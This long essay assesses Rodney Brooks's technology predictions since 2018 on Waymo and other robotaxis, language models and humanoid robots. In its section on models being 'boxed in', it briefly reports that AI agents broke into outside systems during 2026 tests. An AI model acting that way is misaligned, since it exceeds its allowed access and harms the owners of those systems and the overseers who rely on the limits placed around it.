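Waymo gave about 4 million rides in 2024, according to a customer email that Brooks (2025) quoted in his January scorecard. At the time, it served San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In 2025 it added Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book through the Uber app and may or may not get a Waymo. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) put the year's total at over 14 million trips.

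Waymo's paid robotaxi rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh 2026, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Its fleet had grown to more than 3,000 vehicles by December 2025, and by August 2026 its San Francisco licence alone covered about 4,000.

Waymo also expanded quickly to new cities. Service in Miami had begun by February 2026, when Waymo (2026) counted six metropolitan areas. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando followed that month and brought the total to ten, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (2026) reported in March. Waymo had promised exactly these five additions for the whole of 2026.

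However, a company can open in a city long before everyone there can ride. San Antonio was one of the February openings, but Waymo (2026) did not announce that anyone in the city could use the service until 14 October. San Diego was on the same list, bringing the total to at least 11 US cities by mid-October.

Growth since the spring is harder to judge. Waymo said in December 2025 that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026), a summary on a forecasting site, found no official figure higher than half a million after March. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, did not give a weekly figure when it discussed its results in July and October. On 17 November a Waymo spokesperson still cited "over half a million trips each week".

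According to the same summary, the cars' weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by 24 November. If weekly rides had stayed at 500,000, the distance driven per ride, including miles without passengers, would have risen from about 8 miles to 12. Longer trips in spread-out cities could explain part of that increase, but it seems more likely that Waymo now gives noticeably more than 500,000 rides a week. It would still have to have grown very fast in the autumn to reach a million by the end of the year.

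In late 2025 Waymo began driving on stretches of two freeways south of San Francisco for customers who had asked for this. According to Brooks, it withdrew its cars from freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. On 4 July its cars helped cause traffic jams that lasted several hours across the north of San Francisco, where crowds had gathered for the fireworks.

Even after this growth, driverless taxis account for a tiny share of American driving. Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day, according to a Washington Post figure that Brooks cites. Waymo's 6 million miles a week are about one mile in 10,000.

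The ride numbers also don't show whether the rides cover their costs, which matters because Brooks's milestones were about viable businesses. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year. The following month the company raised $16 billion from investors, more than 45 times its annual revenue. The investors evidently expect a large business, but they would also have to fund any long period of losses.

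### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, which Amazon owns, is the only other company in the United States that Brooks takes seriously. Its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. At the end of 2025 it gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. Brooks placed it about two years behind Waymo. In July 2026 he wrote that its area in San Francisco had grown but that it was still not really open to the public.

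In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat all the ones that existed at the end of that year, and there were none. By Brooks's count, 2024 was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had said full self-driving would arrive the next year.

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each to step in if necessary. Musk announced in October that the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November that it would double. He had also said the service would reach six other cities in 2025, but Tesla was not operating in any of them at the end of the year. Reports in mid-December said that some cars in Austin were driving without an employee on board, though apparently not with paying customers. Brooks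 concluded that Tesla was three or four years behind where Waymo had been in San Francisco. Tesla's service does not meet even his relaxed definition of driverless, which excludes cars with a safety driver in either front seat.

### What the executives had forecast

Alongside his own forecasts, Brooks tracks the years in which companies expected to have cars at level 4 or 5 on the industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3 the driver can look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within set limits, such as a particular area or good weather, and a level 5 car has no such limits.

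The forecasts came from carmakers such as Tesla and Ford, suppliers such as Continental and Nvidia, and ride companies such as Uber. Audi expected full autonomy by 2017, Ford by 2021, and Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. By Brooks's count, 18 of the 20 forecasts had reached their target dates by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

Brooks's count does not quite add up. In January 2024 he said that the dates for 17 forecasts had passed and six were left, which makes 23. One more fell due in 2024 and three in 2025, so 21 of the 23 should have fallen due by the end of 2025. Both counts leave two forecasts open, and the difference between them does not affect the verdict on the rest.

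Waymo's success does not make these forecasts correct, because each company was forecasting its own product. Several of the companies have since given up. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion on it. Uber gave away its self-driving division in December 2020, along with $400 million.

Forecasts of driverless cars are much older than the current technology. Brooks cites the historian Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, which records that at the 1939 World's Fair GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and that it promised them again at the 1964 fair. These promises support Brooks's point that companies regularly underestimate the difficulty.

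### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car cannot confidently choose an action, it can send its camera images to a staff member, who replies with advice or an instruction but does not steer or brake the car. Brooks gives the examples of telling a car to ignore a dead traffic signal, or to stop trying to turn right and turn left instead.

In November 2025, a lorry was unloading a long pallet outside Brooks's house, on a steep San Francisco street, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. He walked straight at it to make it back away, but it tried twice more. Then it waited, turned part of the way round, paused and drove off uphill. He inferred that someone had finally shown it remotely where to go. He thought a human driver would have realised that the lorry was eventually going to drive up the hill, and would have turned round.

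Waymo has two other groups of helpers. Passengers can call customer service from inside the car. Through an app called Honk, the company also pays people about $20 to do things such as closing a door a passenger left open.

Brooks argues that cars that need remote human help fall short of level 4, since a level 4 car is supposed to manage by itself within its limits. Under the standard from SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the scale, a level 4 car can receive remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives information or advice while the car does the driving. The standard separates this from remote driving, in which the person controls the car in real time.

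How often the cars need help is disputed, and the best figures concern Cruise. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations staff per vehicle. Vogt replied that the mileage figure showed how often a car opened a request for help, and that the car resolved many of these requests before a person looked at them. He said Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. He believed the staff figure included people who cleaned and charged the cars. Brooks, who had called the service truly driverless a year earlier, wrote that he was embarrassed to have been fooled.

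The evidence for Waymo is much weaker. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that, according to reports, the companies' staff sent instructions every one to two miles. A year later he wrote that they were believed to do so every few miles. He did not say where either figure came from, and he complained that the companies do not advertise the rate.

His critics have no better numbers. One reader in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a forum thread about that year's scorecard, had heard from friends that the distance was more than 100 miles. Another, in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026), pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" to California in 2024. But a car under test disengages only when it has to leave its self-driving mode, not when it asks staff for advice and then drives on, so this figure cannot show how often Waymo's staff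 help.

The rate matters because, as Brooks says, the point of a driverless taxi was that nobody would have to pay a driver. But this argument supports a less strict test than the one he uses, namely the number of staff per car. If each car needed a person's attention 4 per cent of the time, the higher of Vogt's figures, one assistant could look after 25 cars, as long as no two needed help at once, and the company would save most of the cost of drivers. Brooks came close to this test in 2025, when he predicted that the rate of human intervention would decide whether driverless taxis are profitable.

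### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars sometimes all request help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco put out the traffic signals. Under local rules, drivers must treat a junction with dead signals as an all-way stop. Many of Waymo's cars stopped and stayed where they were, blocking normally busy junctions.

Three days after the power cut, Waymo said its cars were designed to treat dead signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog that delayed some of the answers. Waymo had paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they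 could act more decisively.

If 1,000 cars share 40 assistants and all ask for help at once, each assistant has a backlog of 25 requests. At ten seconds per request, the last car waits more than four minutes, probably in the middle of a junction, and by then the first cars may have reached another dead signal. Vogt had said in 2023 that Cruise prepared for such bursts by keeping more staff than it needed on average.

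Brooks thought that Waymo had left a debugging feature in its software without enough people to support it, and was now removing the feature to solve the problem. Waymo says the cars could already do the job and were contacting staff as a precaution. If Waymo is right, cars that contact staff less often should get through the next large power cut safely, but if the staff were catching real mistakes, some of those mistakes will now happen on the street. Brooks also asked what would happen after an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the staff would have to look after themselves.

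### The predictions marked twice

In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition of "driverless" to allow remote help, but only for the prediction about 50 cities. The table below applies first his original definition and then the relaxed one to all five predictions.

| Prediction | No human help of any kind | Remote help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First limited service, NET 2022 | Held | Failed if Chandler counts as part of a major city, otherwise held |
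| 10 cities, NET 2025 | Held | Held |
| 50 cities, NET 2028 | Almost certain to hold | Very likely to hold |
| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in one city, NET 2032 | Still open | Failed, by about eight years |
| All streets of Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village, NET 2035 | Still open | Still open |

The relaxed meaning clearly changes one verdict, on arbitrary pick-up and drop-off. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service resembled what he had predicted, eight years ahead of his forecast. He did not count it because of the remote staff and because Waymo chooses exactly where to stop, sometimes half a block from his house in the rain, which a human driver would not do.

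The complaint about stopping places is fair, but it isn't enough to make the prediction correct. Brooks's table lists two kinds of service, one with marked stops like a bus and one like Uber, and a car that comes within half a block of any address is much closer to Uber. Whether the prediction holds therefore depends on the remote staff.

Brooks's 2018 post does not mention remote staff, but he published a rule about them several years before he needed it to avoid a failed prediction. In January 2019, commenting on the first taxi prediction, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In January 2021, his questions to reporters also covered people who merely monitor a car or set a point for it to drive to. The charge of "rules lawyering" in the 2026 forum thread is therefore too harsh, though the rule did become broader, since the 2019 wording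 covers operating a car but not advising it.

The first prediction is harder to judge. If remote help is allowed, the public service in Chandler began more than a year before the earliest date Brooks had predicted. However, Chandler is a suburb, and he had specified a major city. The service was also far too small to be a viable business. If it does not count, the first limited service was Cruise's in San Francisco in 2022, the earliest year Brooks had predicted, and the prediction holds.

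The predictions about 10 and 50 cities come out the same either way. Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024 and reached ten in February 2026, so the ten-city date held by a little over a year. Brooks argued that Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Under the company's own plans, the increase would have been smaller, since it said in February that it was preparing for more than 20 further cities, some of them abroad. If it had opened them all in 2026, it would have needed only to roughly double in 2027. But by mid-October it had announced far fewer openings, and going from about a dozen cities to 50 in a little over a year would be much faster than any of its past growth.

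Brooks allowed remote help when judging a prediction that was very likely to hold anyway, but not when judging the one that would have failed as a result. If he allowed it throughout, he would have two failures among the NET and NIML dates closed so far, or three counting Chandler.

Brooks also got the order of events wrong, which the two columns do not show. He expected limited services to spread to 50 cities before any city had a service that would take passengers wherever they liked. Waymo instead had a nearly unrestricted service in San Francisco when it operated in only three cities, and it then expanded that service to other cities. Cities did not have to build marked stops or reserve lanes, and Waymo did not need drivers for the same cars at other hours. Brooks had assumed that the cars would need more help from their surroundings, but they got that help from staff.

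The last prediction will test how far that approach can go, because it requires a service on every street of two old and crowded neighbourhoods. Brooks noted in January 2023 that he never saw the companies' cars collecting data on his own difficult block in San Francisco, though he saw them a block away. Cambridgeport also has snowy winters, while none of the ten cities that Waymo served in March 2026 normally gets more than a dusting of snow.

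## Language models and general AI: forecasts and results since 2018

When Brooks dated his predictions in January 2018, AI programs could label photographs, recognise speech and beat the best human players at Go, but no chatbot could spend half an hour discussing whatever subject a person chose. Large language models changed that within five years. Eight of the 14 predictions in his robotics and AI table need no robot. Six of those are about opinion, such as what journalists would write about deep learning or what researchers would agree was the next big thing, and the other two describe a machine. The table below gives the five predictions that language models affect most, with Brooks's own marks.

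| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's mark |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct |
| The press and researchers generally stop using the Turing Test and Asimov's three laws as measures of progress | NET 2022 | Correct |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into recognisable patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
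| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |

### What the press would say

In January 2020 Brooks saw more and more opinion pieces announcing the end of deep learning, written by people who were not reporters. He thought reporters were not quite saying so themselves, though Axios and WIRED were close. A year later he decided that "we are there", mainly because of an article in The Economist about AI's limitations.

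That was lenient, because in the same scorecard Brooks complained that hype was still the main subject of AI stories in the popular press. Five years later, in January 2026, he wrote that AI was at "peak popular hype", in the craziest of the cycles he had watched over 50 years. Much of that hype was about language models, which are a product of deep learning. The prediction failed as worded in 2018, and counting it as a failure would lower his record on closed BY dates from six right out of nine to five.

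The second prediction, that the press would mature beyond the Turing Test and Asimov's three laws, is easier to defend. Brooks wrote "I wish, I really wish" next to it. In the Turing Test a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and Asimov's laws are rules for robots from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In January 2023 Brooks noted that the Turing Test was missing from the breathless coverage of ChatGPT, and that the performance of such systems, though inconsistent, went far beyond the old comparisons. His later comments do not mention Asimov's laws. A NET date fails only if the event comes early, and nobody claims that it did. However, reporters may have lost interest in the test only because machines began to do well at it.

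### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Facebook, commented under the original post that he agreed with almost everything in it but would have replaced "deep learning" with "supervised learning" throughout. Supervised learning means training a program on examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs that people have marked "cat" or "not cat". LeCun defined deep learning more broadly, as assembling adjustable blocks into a network and improving them by gradient-based methods. These methods calculate how much each number in the network contributed to the error in its output, then adjust every number slightly to reduce that error. He said this idea was "simply not going away", and compared it to the idea of the heat engine, which had survived even if steam engines had disappeared.

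Brooks answered that he had meant the hype around deep learning would burst, not that deep learning would go away. He predicted that within a few years there would be "a new poster child" for the power of AI, with its own hype bubble. He suggested measuring this by whether applicants to the top graduate schools mentioned the new thing more often than deep learning, which was then the phrase they used most.

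LeCun was right about the technology. Developers train language models by gradient-based methods, in networks much larger than those of 2018. His proposed change of wording would also have improved the prediction. If Brooks had predicted a next big thing beyond *supervised* learning, language models would have met it with much less argument. The longest stage of their training is self-supervised, which means it needs no labels from people because the next word in the text serves as the right answer. Labelled examples come later, when developers teach the model to follow instructions.

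### Whether language models are beyond deep learning

In his reply to LeCun, Brooks gave the prediction a looser meaning, in which the next big thing only has to be the next thing everyone talks about. He used that meaning again in his January 2022 scorecard, describing the prediction as one about what would replace deep learning as "the go to hot topic in AI" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2022). Language models clearly pass this test. They would probably pass the test about graduate applications too, though Brooks has not published a count.

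Language models fail the table's "beyond deep learning" test because, by Brooks's own account, they are built on deep learning. In January 2025 he described their design as a stack of layers. Numbers representing the text so far enter at the bottom. In each layer, simple units multiply their inputs by stored numbers called weights, add up the results and apply a threshold. A likely next word comes out at the top, and the program feeds it back in at the bottom to get the word after that. A year later he traced the units to work published between 1943 and 1960, and the training method to work that ended around 1982. Deep learning added more layers, about 12 of them in 2012, and he wrote that language models "are built on top of these sorts of networks".

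If language models do not count, the prediction stays open until the end of 2027, and Brooks has given a reason to expect it to fail. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he forecast that several replacements for these old units would appear but that none would clearly win before 2036. A different kind of system could still fulfil the prediction. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, Brooks favoured "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the older kind of program that manipulates explicit symbols. A new journal had started, and many researchers seemed to be converging on the idea, but he did not expect it to last.

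The following January, Brooks named language models instead. New Savanna (2024) reproduces the passage, in which he says the answer was clear by March 2023 and claims victory. He admits he was "a little lucky" with the years, and luckier still that the key paper had already appeared when he made the prediction.

The year was a close call because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the earliest date Brooks had allowed. He argues that it was in the public mind that December but did not become the big thing until 2023, which is fair, since the prediction depends on general agreement. Predicting that the paper already existed was safer than he suggests. If research ideas take 10 to 20 years to mature, as he believes, then anything that became big between 2023 and 2027 would almost certainly have had published papers by 2018.

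His 2018 comment on the row also predicted that there would be many claims to the title before 2023 and that none would pan out. The first part came true within three days, as readers began nominating their own projects under the post. He was wrong about the second part, because people made large claims for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ChatGPT came from the same line of models.

### Brooks on language models, 2021 to 2026

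Brooks was among those who dismissed GPT-3. In January 2021 he endorsed comparing it to a ouija board, in which people see whatever they wish to see. He wrote that the model had words and the relationships between them but no model of the world, and that its random rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". He also complained, reasonably, that the Guardian had credited GPT-3 with writing an essay of about 1,100 words. The newspaper's journalists had made the essay by cutting and joining eight GPT-3 texts of about 500 words each.

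Brooks went further and claimed that such a model "was actually invented, using neural networks, back in 1956". That year Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published a volume of papers whose preface described a machine that could pass Turing's test without thinking, by looking up a stored response to every possible input. Brooks wrote that GPT-3 was just like that machine, except that nobody in 1956 knew how to train it.

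A reader called this absurd, saying that training was the hard part and that Brooks had ignored what the model could do. GPT-3 could do arithmetic and solve Winograd schemas, puzzles where the meaning of a pronoun depends on common knowledge, without specific training for either. Brooks stood by what he had written.

The reader had the better argument. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, so it could not store a separate answer to each sequence. Even if most of those sequences are nonsense, the model had to work out many of its answers by applying patterns to inputs it had never seen. Shannon and McCarthy's objection was about a machine that looks up stored answers.

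Brooks also had reservations about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He called it a real push forward, but said it did not advance AI or machine learning and might never revolutionise drug discovery. He thought that in 30 years nobody would look back fondly on the AI advances of 2020. In 2024, two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His doubt about drug discovery may still prove right.

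ChatGPT did not change Brooks's view at first. In January 2023 he told people to calm down, because neither very powerful AI nor the end of the world was around the corner. He said language models "may find a niche" but were not a foundation for generally intelligent systems, and he predicted that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build reliable products with them. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he wrote that people were again mistaking an AI demo for a sign that the whole world had changed.

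A year later he called language models the next big thing in AI. The two statements are consistent only if "big" can mean that people are excited about something, which is how he had explained the term to LeCun. "Niche" was a bad description of a technology that millions of people were already using. The claim about foundations is still disputed.

By January 2025 Brooks was more impressed. He was surprised that the models worked as well as they did, and wrote that they "miraculously" seemed to form a representation that was partly independent of any one human language, which would explain why they can translate. But he thought they were often looking up an answer in their weights, and perhaps merging the answers to similar questions. He argued that because a model only picks likely next words, it mixes trustworthy passages with invented ones, and users cannot tell which is which.

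Brooks himself got false information from ChatGPT while adapting a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a chip) to Apple's M1 chip. It gave him detailed instructions for calling functions in Apple's software. The functions did not exist, though their names looked just like Apple's other function names. When he asked for the documentation, ChatGPT replied that there were no such functions and apologised.

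That is a good example of the fault, but the explanation goes too far. "Picks likely next words" describes only the last step and leaves open how much computation the network does to determine which words are likely. For instance, being able to follow a correct proof helps in predicting its next line.

### Conversation and lasting memory

Brooks has marked only one of these five predictions as too optimistic, the one about a conversational agent. When he reviewed it in January 2024, he thought half of it had happened. People could speak to ChatGPT and hear its replies, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it lacked lasting memory. A model works from what Brooks calls its token buffer, which holds the text of the current conversation up to a maximum length, and the conversation does not change the network.

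In January 2026 Brooks marked this prediction wrong. He wrote that language models would need a side mechanism, some form of memory for particular past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself. He said work on this was under way but had "a ways to go". He also suggested that the agent might have arrived on time if language models had never come along, though it would have spoken less well. He gave no evidence for that, and the talking devices of 2018 give little reason to believe it. One reader who had bought his family a Google Home for Christmas told Brooks that they quickly reached its limits, for example when someone tried to send an email.

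ChatGPT already had a side mechanism of the kind he described. In 2024 OpenAI let it save notes about a user, and in April 2025 let it draw on the user's past conversations as well. Before the model answers, other software adds relevant notes or extracts to the text in its buffer, without changing the model's weights. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the chatbot can leave nuts out of a recipe in June. A product with hundreds of millions of users was carrying long-term context, in the ordinary sense of the words, before the end of 2025, and Brooks could have marked the prediction correct.

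Brooks was applying a stricter test than the one in the table. He wanted an agent that stays coherent and talks as though it follows people's lives, feelings and expectations. One of his readers had proposed something similar in 2018, pointing out that real conversation involves setting shared goals and keeping track of them, and that systems built for chit-chat seem fine briefly but then lose coherence. Saved notes don't solve that problem, because the software can fetch the wrong note, miss the right one, or keep using an old one after the facts have changed.

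The standard became stricter after Brooks made the prediction, as it did with driverless taxis. The change saved him from a failed prediction about taxis but caused one here, which is evidence against the view that he bends definitions in his own favour.

Brooks may have been too generous about the other half of the row. Many people now recognise a chatbot's writing by its stock phrases and frequent praise for the question. If those count as recognisable and repeated patterns, the prediction failed, though not for the reason he gives.

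### The mouse

The same gap explains the prediction that Brooks has left open until 2030, which concerns an AI system with an ongoing existence. He meant a system whose days do not simply repeat each other, as he said they did for every AI system in 2018. He said then that explaining this would take a whole new blog post. He came closest to explaining it in January 2026, when he described an ability that AI systems lack, which is to understand the world continuously, including what will be the same as yesterday and what has probably changed.

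Saved notes let a chatbot carry some information from one day to the next, but a mouse does much more. After a fright in one corner of a kitchen, a mouse behaves differently there from then on, without anyone having to record the event and remind it at the right moment. A language model's weights normally stay fixed from the end of training until its developers release a new version.

Brooks will be right unless such a system exists by the end of 2029, but he has set no test for "the level of a mouse". Suppose that in 2029 a software agent has run for a year, keeping its own records and changing its methods when they fail. It would know far more than a mouse about anything people have written down, and much less about finding food or avoiding predators. A program with no body might qualify, because this prediction is about "an AI system", while the later ones about a dog and a six-year-old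 are about a robot. Unless someone settles the criteria beforehand, the result will depend on Brooks's judgment of the agent at the time.

### "Point solutions" and the distance to general AI

Under his table of AI predictions, Brooks added a broader forecast that there would be no general intelligence that could "suddenly do all sorts of things that humans (or chimpanzees) can do". He instead expected point solutions, systems that each do one job, "for a long, long time to come".

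Brooks's forecast has held for physical machines but failed within about five years for work with text. The same chatbot translates letters, writes programs, explains tax forms and helps with homework, and its developers did not build a separate system for each task. Language models are still not general AI, since METR found that they did much worse at tasks needing judgement than at programming. Brooks's forecast did not allow for a system that can do many kinds of task but does some much better than others.

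He also wrote that people were "less than 1%" of the way to building machines with human-level intelligence and physical ability, with no real ideas about how to reach 5%. He admitted making up the numbers and apologised in case they were ten times too high. Nobody can test the figures because there is no known way to measure the whole distance.

Brooks once gave a date for general AI with a probability attached. For his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked leading researchers to name the year by which there would be an even chance of general AI. Brooks said 2200, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029. If the chance were the same every year from 2018, an even chance by 2200 would mean about 0.4 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent before 2050. Brooks would presumably put the early years lower, since he thinks several inventions have to come first, but someone who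 gives 2200 as the halfway point should still not treat general AI before 2050 as impossible.

He offered something easier to check in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, a series of posts from the same year. He proposed that researchers aim for four abilities of children:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language understanding of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
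- the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

Language models have made the most progress on the second, language. They handle written language that no four-year-old could follow, but a four-year-old can keep up with several relatives talking at once in a noisy kitchen and usually knows which of them is talking to her. Models that accept images can name far more objects than a toddler, but a toddler needs only a few examples to learn a new object. Social understanding is the hardest of the four to judge from text, because a model can describe what a hurt friend needs without having to notice that a friend is hurt. No single age fits a language model across these comparisons, which gives some support to Brooks's view that people misjudge machines when they rate them as they would rate a person.

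### Programming, mathematics and research

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that people were "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job, replacing scientists with AI programs, or revolutionizing the role of doctors. He said tasks might shift but the jobs were not going away.

Brooks based his argument on past forecasts. In 2011, after IBM's Watson had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM planned a physician's assistant that might be available in as little as 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main figures in deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would be better within five years. Brooks observed that the world needed more radiologists than ever, and that they used deep learning as a tool. Such cases are a good reason to distrust the next confident announcement, but they do not show that it is wrong, because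 each of those systems was far less capable than the ones that followed.

Brooks's literal claim about coding has held so far. Even at Anthropic, which probably relies on AI programming as heavily as any company, employees still describe AI mainly as an assistant, and Naam's estimates for Google and OpenAI are consistent with this.

But in the same post Brooks mocked the idea that a model could "program as well as a human computer programmer", and that part has aged badly. By late 2026 the best models could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about a week, at least when a computer could check the result. Brooks's own view has shifted somewhat. In January 2026 he praised the "rapid evolution of coding assistants", citing a report by Peter Norvig, a former head of research at Google who had tried them. Brooks called this evolution real progress in a "high impact, but narrow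 use field".

Calling software "narrow" understates its importance. It runs much of the economy, and AI researchers spend much of their time writing it. The claim about jobs is also weak, because "on the verge" gives no date and a job can shrink a great deal without disappearing. Brooks did not say how many programmers he expected companies to employ.

Brooks's warning that nobody can tell good output from invented output applies least where a computer can check the work, as in programming and mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The warning still applies to most other work. For example, a legal brief may cite a case that does not exist, and somebody has to look it up.

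AI research falls between the two. METR's cautious finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the strongest evidence against Brooks's expectation of slow progress, while the weak test designs that METR got from the models support his view. A program that runs experiments quickly but chooses them poorly does not replace a scientist, but it may make the scientist much faster. For the argument about an AI takeover, the speed of research matters more than whether anyone loses a job.

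### The "boxed in" prediction

In his newest forecast on language models, which covers the years up to 1 January 2036, Brooks predicts that models that can explain which data led to which output will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also predicts that developers will surround models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", most of which they have not invented yet, and that companies will compete over those mechanisms.

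The second part of the forecast looks sound. Programming tools run the code that a model writes and return the error messages to it so it can try again. Companies that supervise other firms' AI have begun to advertise, and Brooks saw their slogans on buses in San Francisco, including "When your AI goes off leash". In 2026, agents broke into outside systems during tests, which showed how much depends on the limits placed around a model and that those limits can fail.

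Brooks said in January 2026 that more training does not necessarily make models better, but that constraining them does. Progress in programming suggests that both can help. Developers use the same automatic checks in training, to reward the model for getting things right, and later in the running product, to catch errors. The use in training improves the model itself. Brooks had doubted the approach of training larger networks on more text, and reports of disappointing results from it gave him some support at the time. He said little about training by reward, which has produced many of the gains since.

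The first part is faring worse. As a sign of progress, Brooks points to Google's Gemini, which now gives real citations with links. These let a reader check a statement, but they do not show which sentences in the training data led the model to write it. Coding assistants, his own example of a successful deployment, do not trace their output to training data either. Programmers trust the code because it passes its tests. Unless this changes, explanation will turn out to be less important than he expected, and checking more important.

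Brooks wrote in his mid-2026 post that he intends to report on the forecast every January until 2037. He has not said what result would count against it.

### A forecast from the other side

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also compared what it had written about 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, so a change that the scenario fitted into 12 months would take about 18. It judged that most of the events it had described were about on schedule. Naam's later comparison, based on companies' internal tasks, was much harsher.

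*AI 2027* gave figures for particular dates, so its makers could say roughly how much too fast or too slow their forecasts were. Brooks's predictions about language and conversation seldom allow that. The next big thing, for example, either arrived or it did not, and the closest he came to a quantity was a percentage he admitted making up. But *AI 2027* had been out for less than a year when its makers graded it, and it covered a field they follow every day, whereas Brooks has kept grading predictions he made before the first GPT model existed.

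The AI Futures Project and Brooks also erred in opposite directions. The project expected the measured quantities to rise faster than they did. Brooks expected language models to stay out of serious products, then to find a niche, and each time they spread further than he had predicted. The only error he admitted in this group of predictions was about the conversational agent. He thought he had been too optimistic, but this was the prediction that the products of 2025 came closest to matching.

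## Robot hands, humanoids and household robots: forecasts and results since 2018

Language models spread faster than Brooks expected, but no robot that handles objects or moves around a house has arrived earlier than he predicted. His 2018 list has six predictions about such robots, with ten separate dates.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | State by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
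| A robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps | Laboratory NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | Laboratory date held; products open |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | NET 2028 | Marked correct 18 months early |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Laboratory NET 2025; deployed NET 2028 | Laboratory date held; deployment marked correct 18 months early |
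| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it | NIML | Open |

All four dates Brooks has closed are "no earlier than" dates, which are correct if nothing appears before then. In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote that he had expected more progress on these problems after eight years, and that the lack of it would harm people who are about to grow old. His reasons for expecting slow progress, and the robots of 2025 and 2026, are a better guide to the six open dates than his marks on the closed ones.

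### The case against today's humanoids

Brooks explained his doubts about humanoid robots in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoids to take over manual jobs without anyone having to redesign the workplace. Figure's chief executive has written that the choice is between millions of kinds of robot and one humanoid that can do millions of tasks. Tesla's chief executive has said that its humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion. Both plans require robots that can use their hands about as well as people do, and Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades.

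Brooks makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. When he asked venture capitalists for money to build more of his robots, some wondered why he bothered, since in their view everyone knew that humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years.

In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to pick up and stack blocks. A few years later engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, whose two fingers move together and apart. It is still the usual robot hand, and the German firm Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers like a person's, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

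### What touch contributes

Brooks's main argument is that human dexterity depends on touch. He points to two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, fumbles with the match she finally grasps, and takes four times as long.

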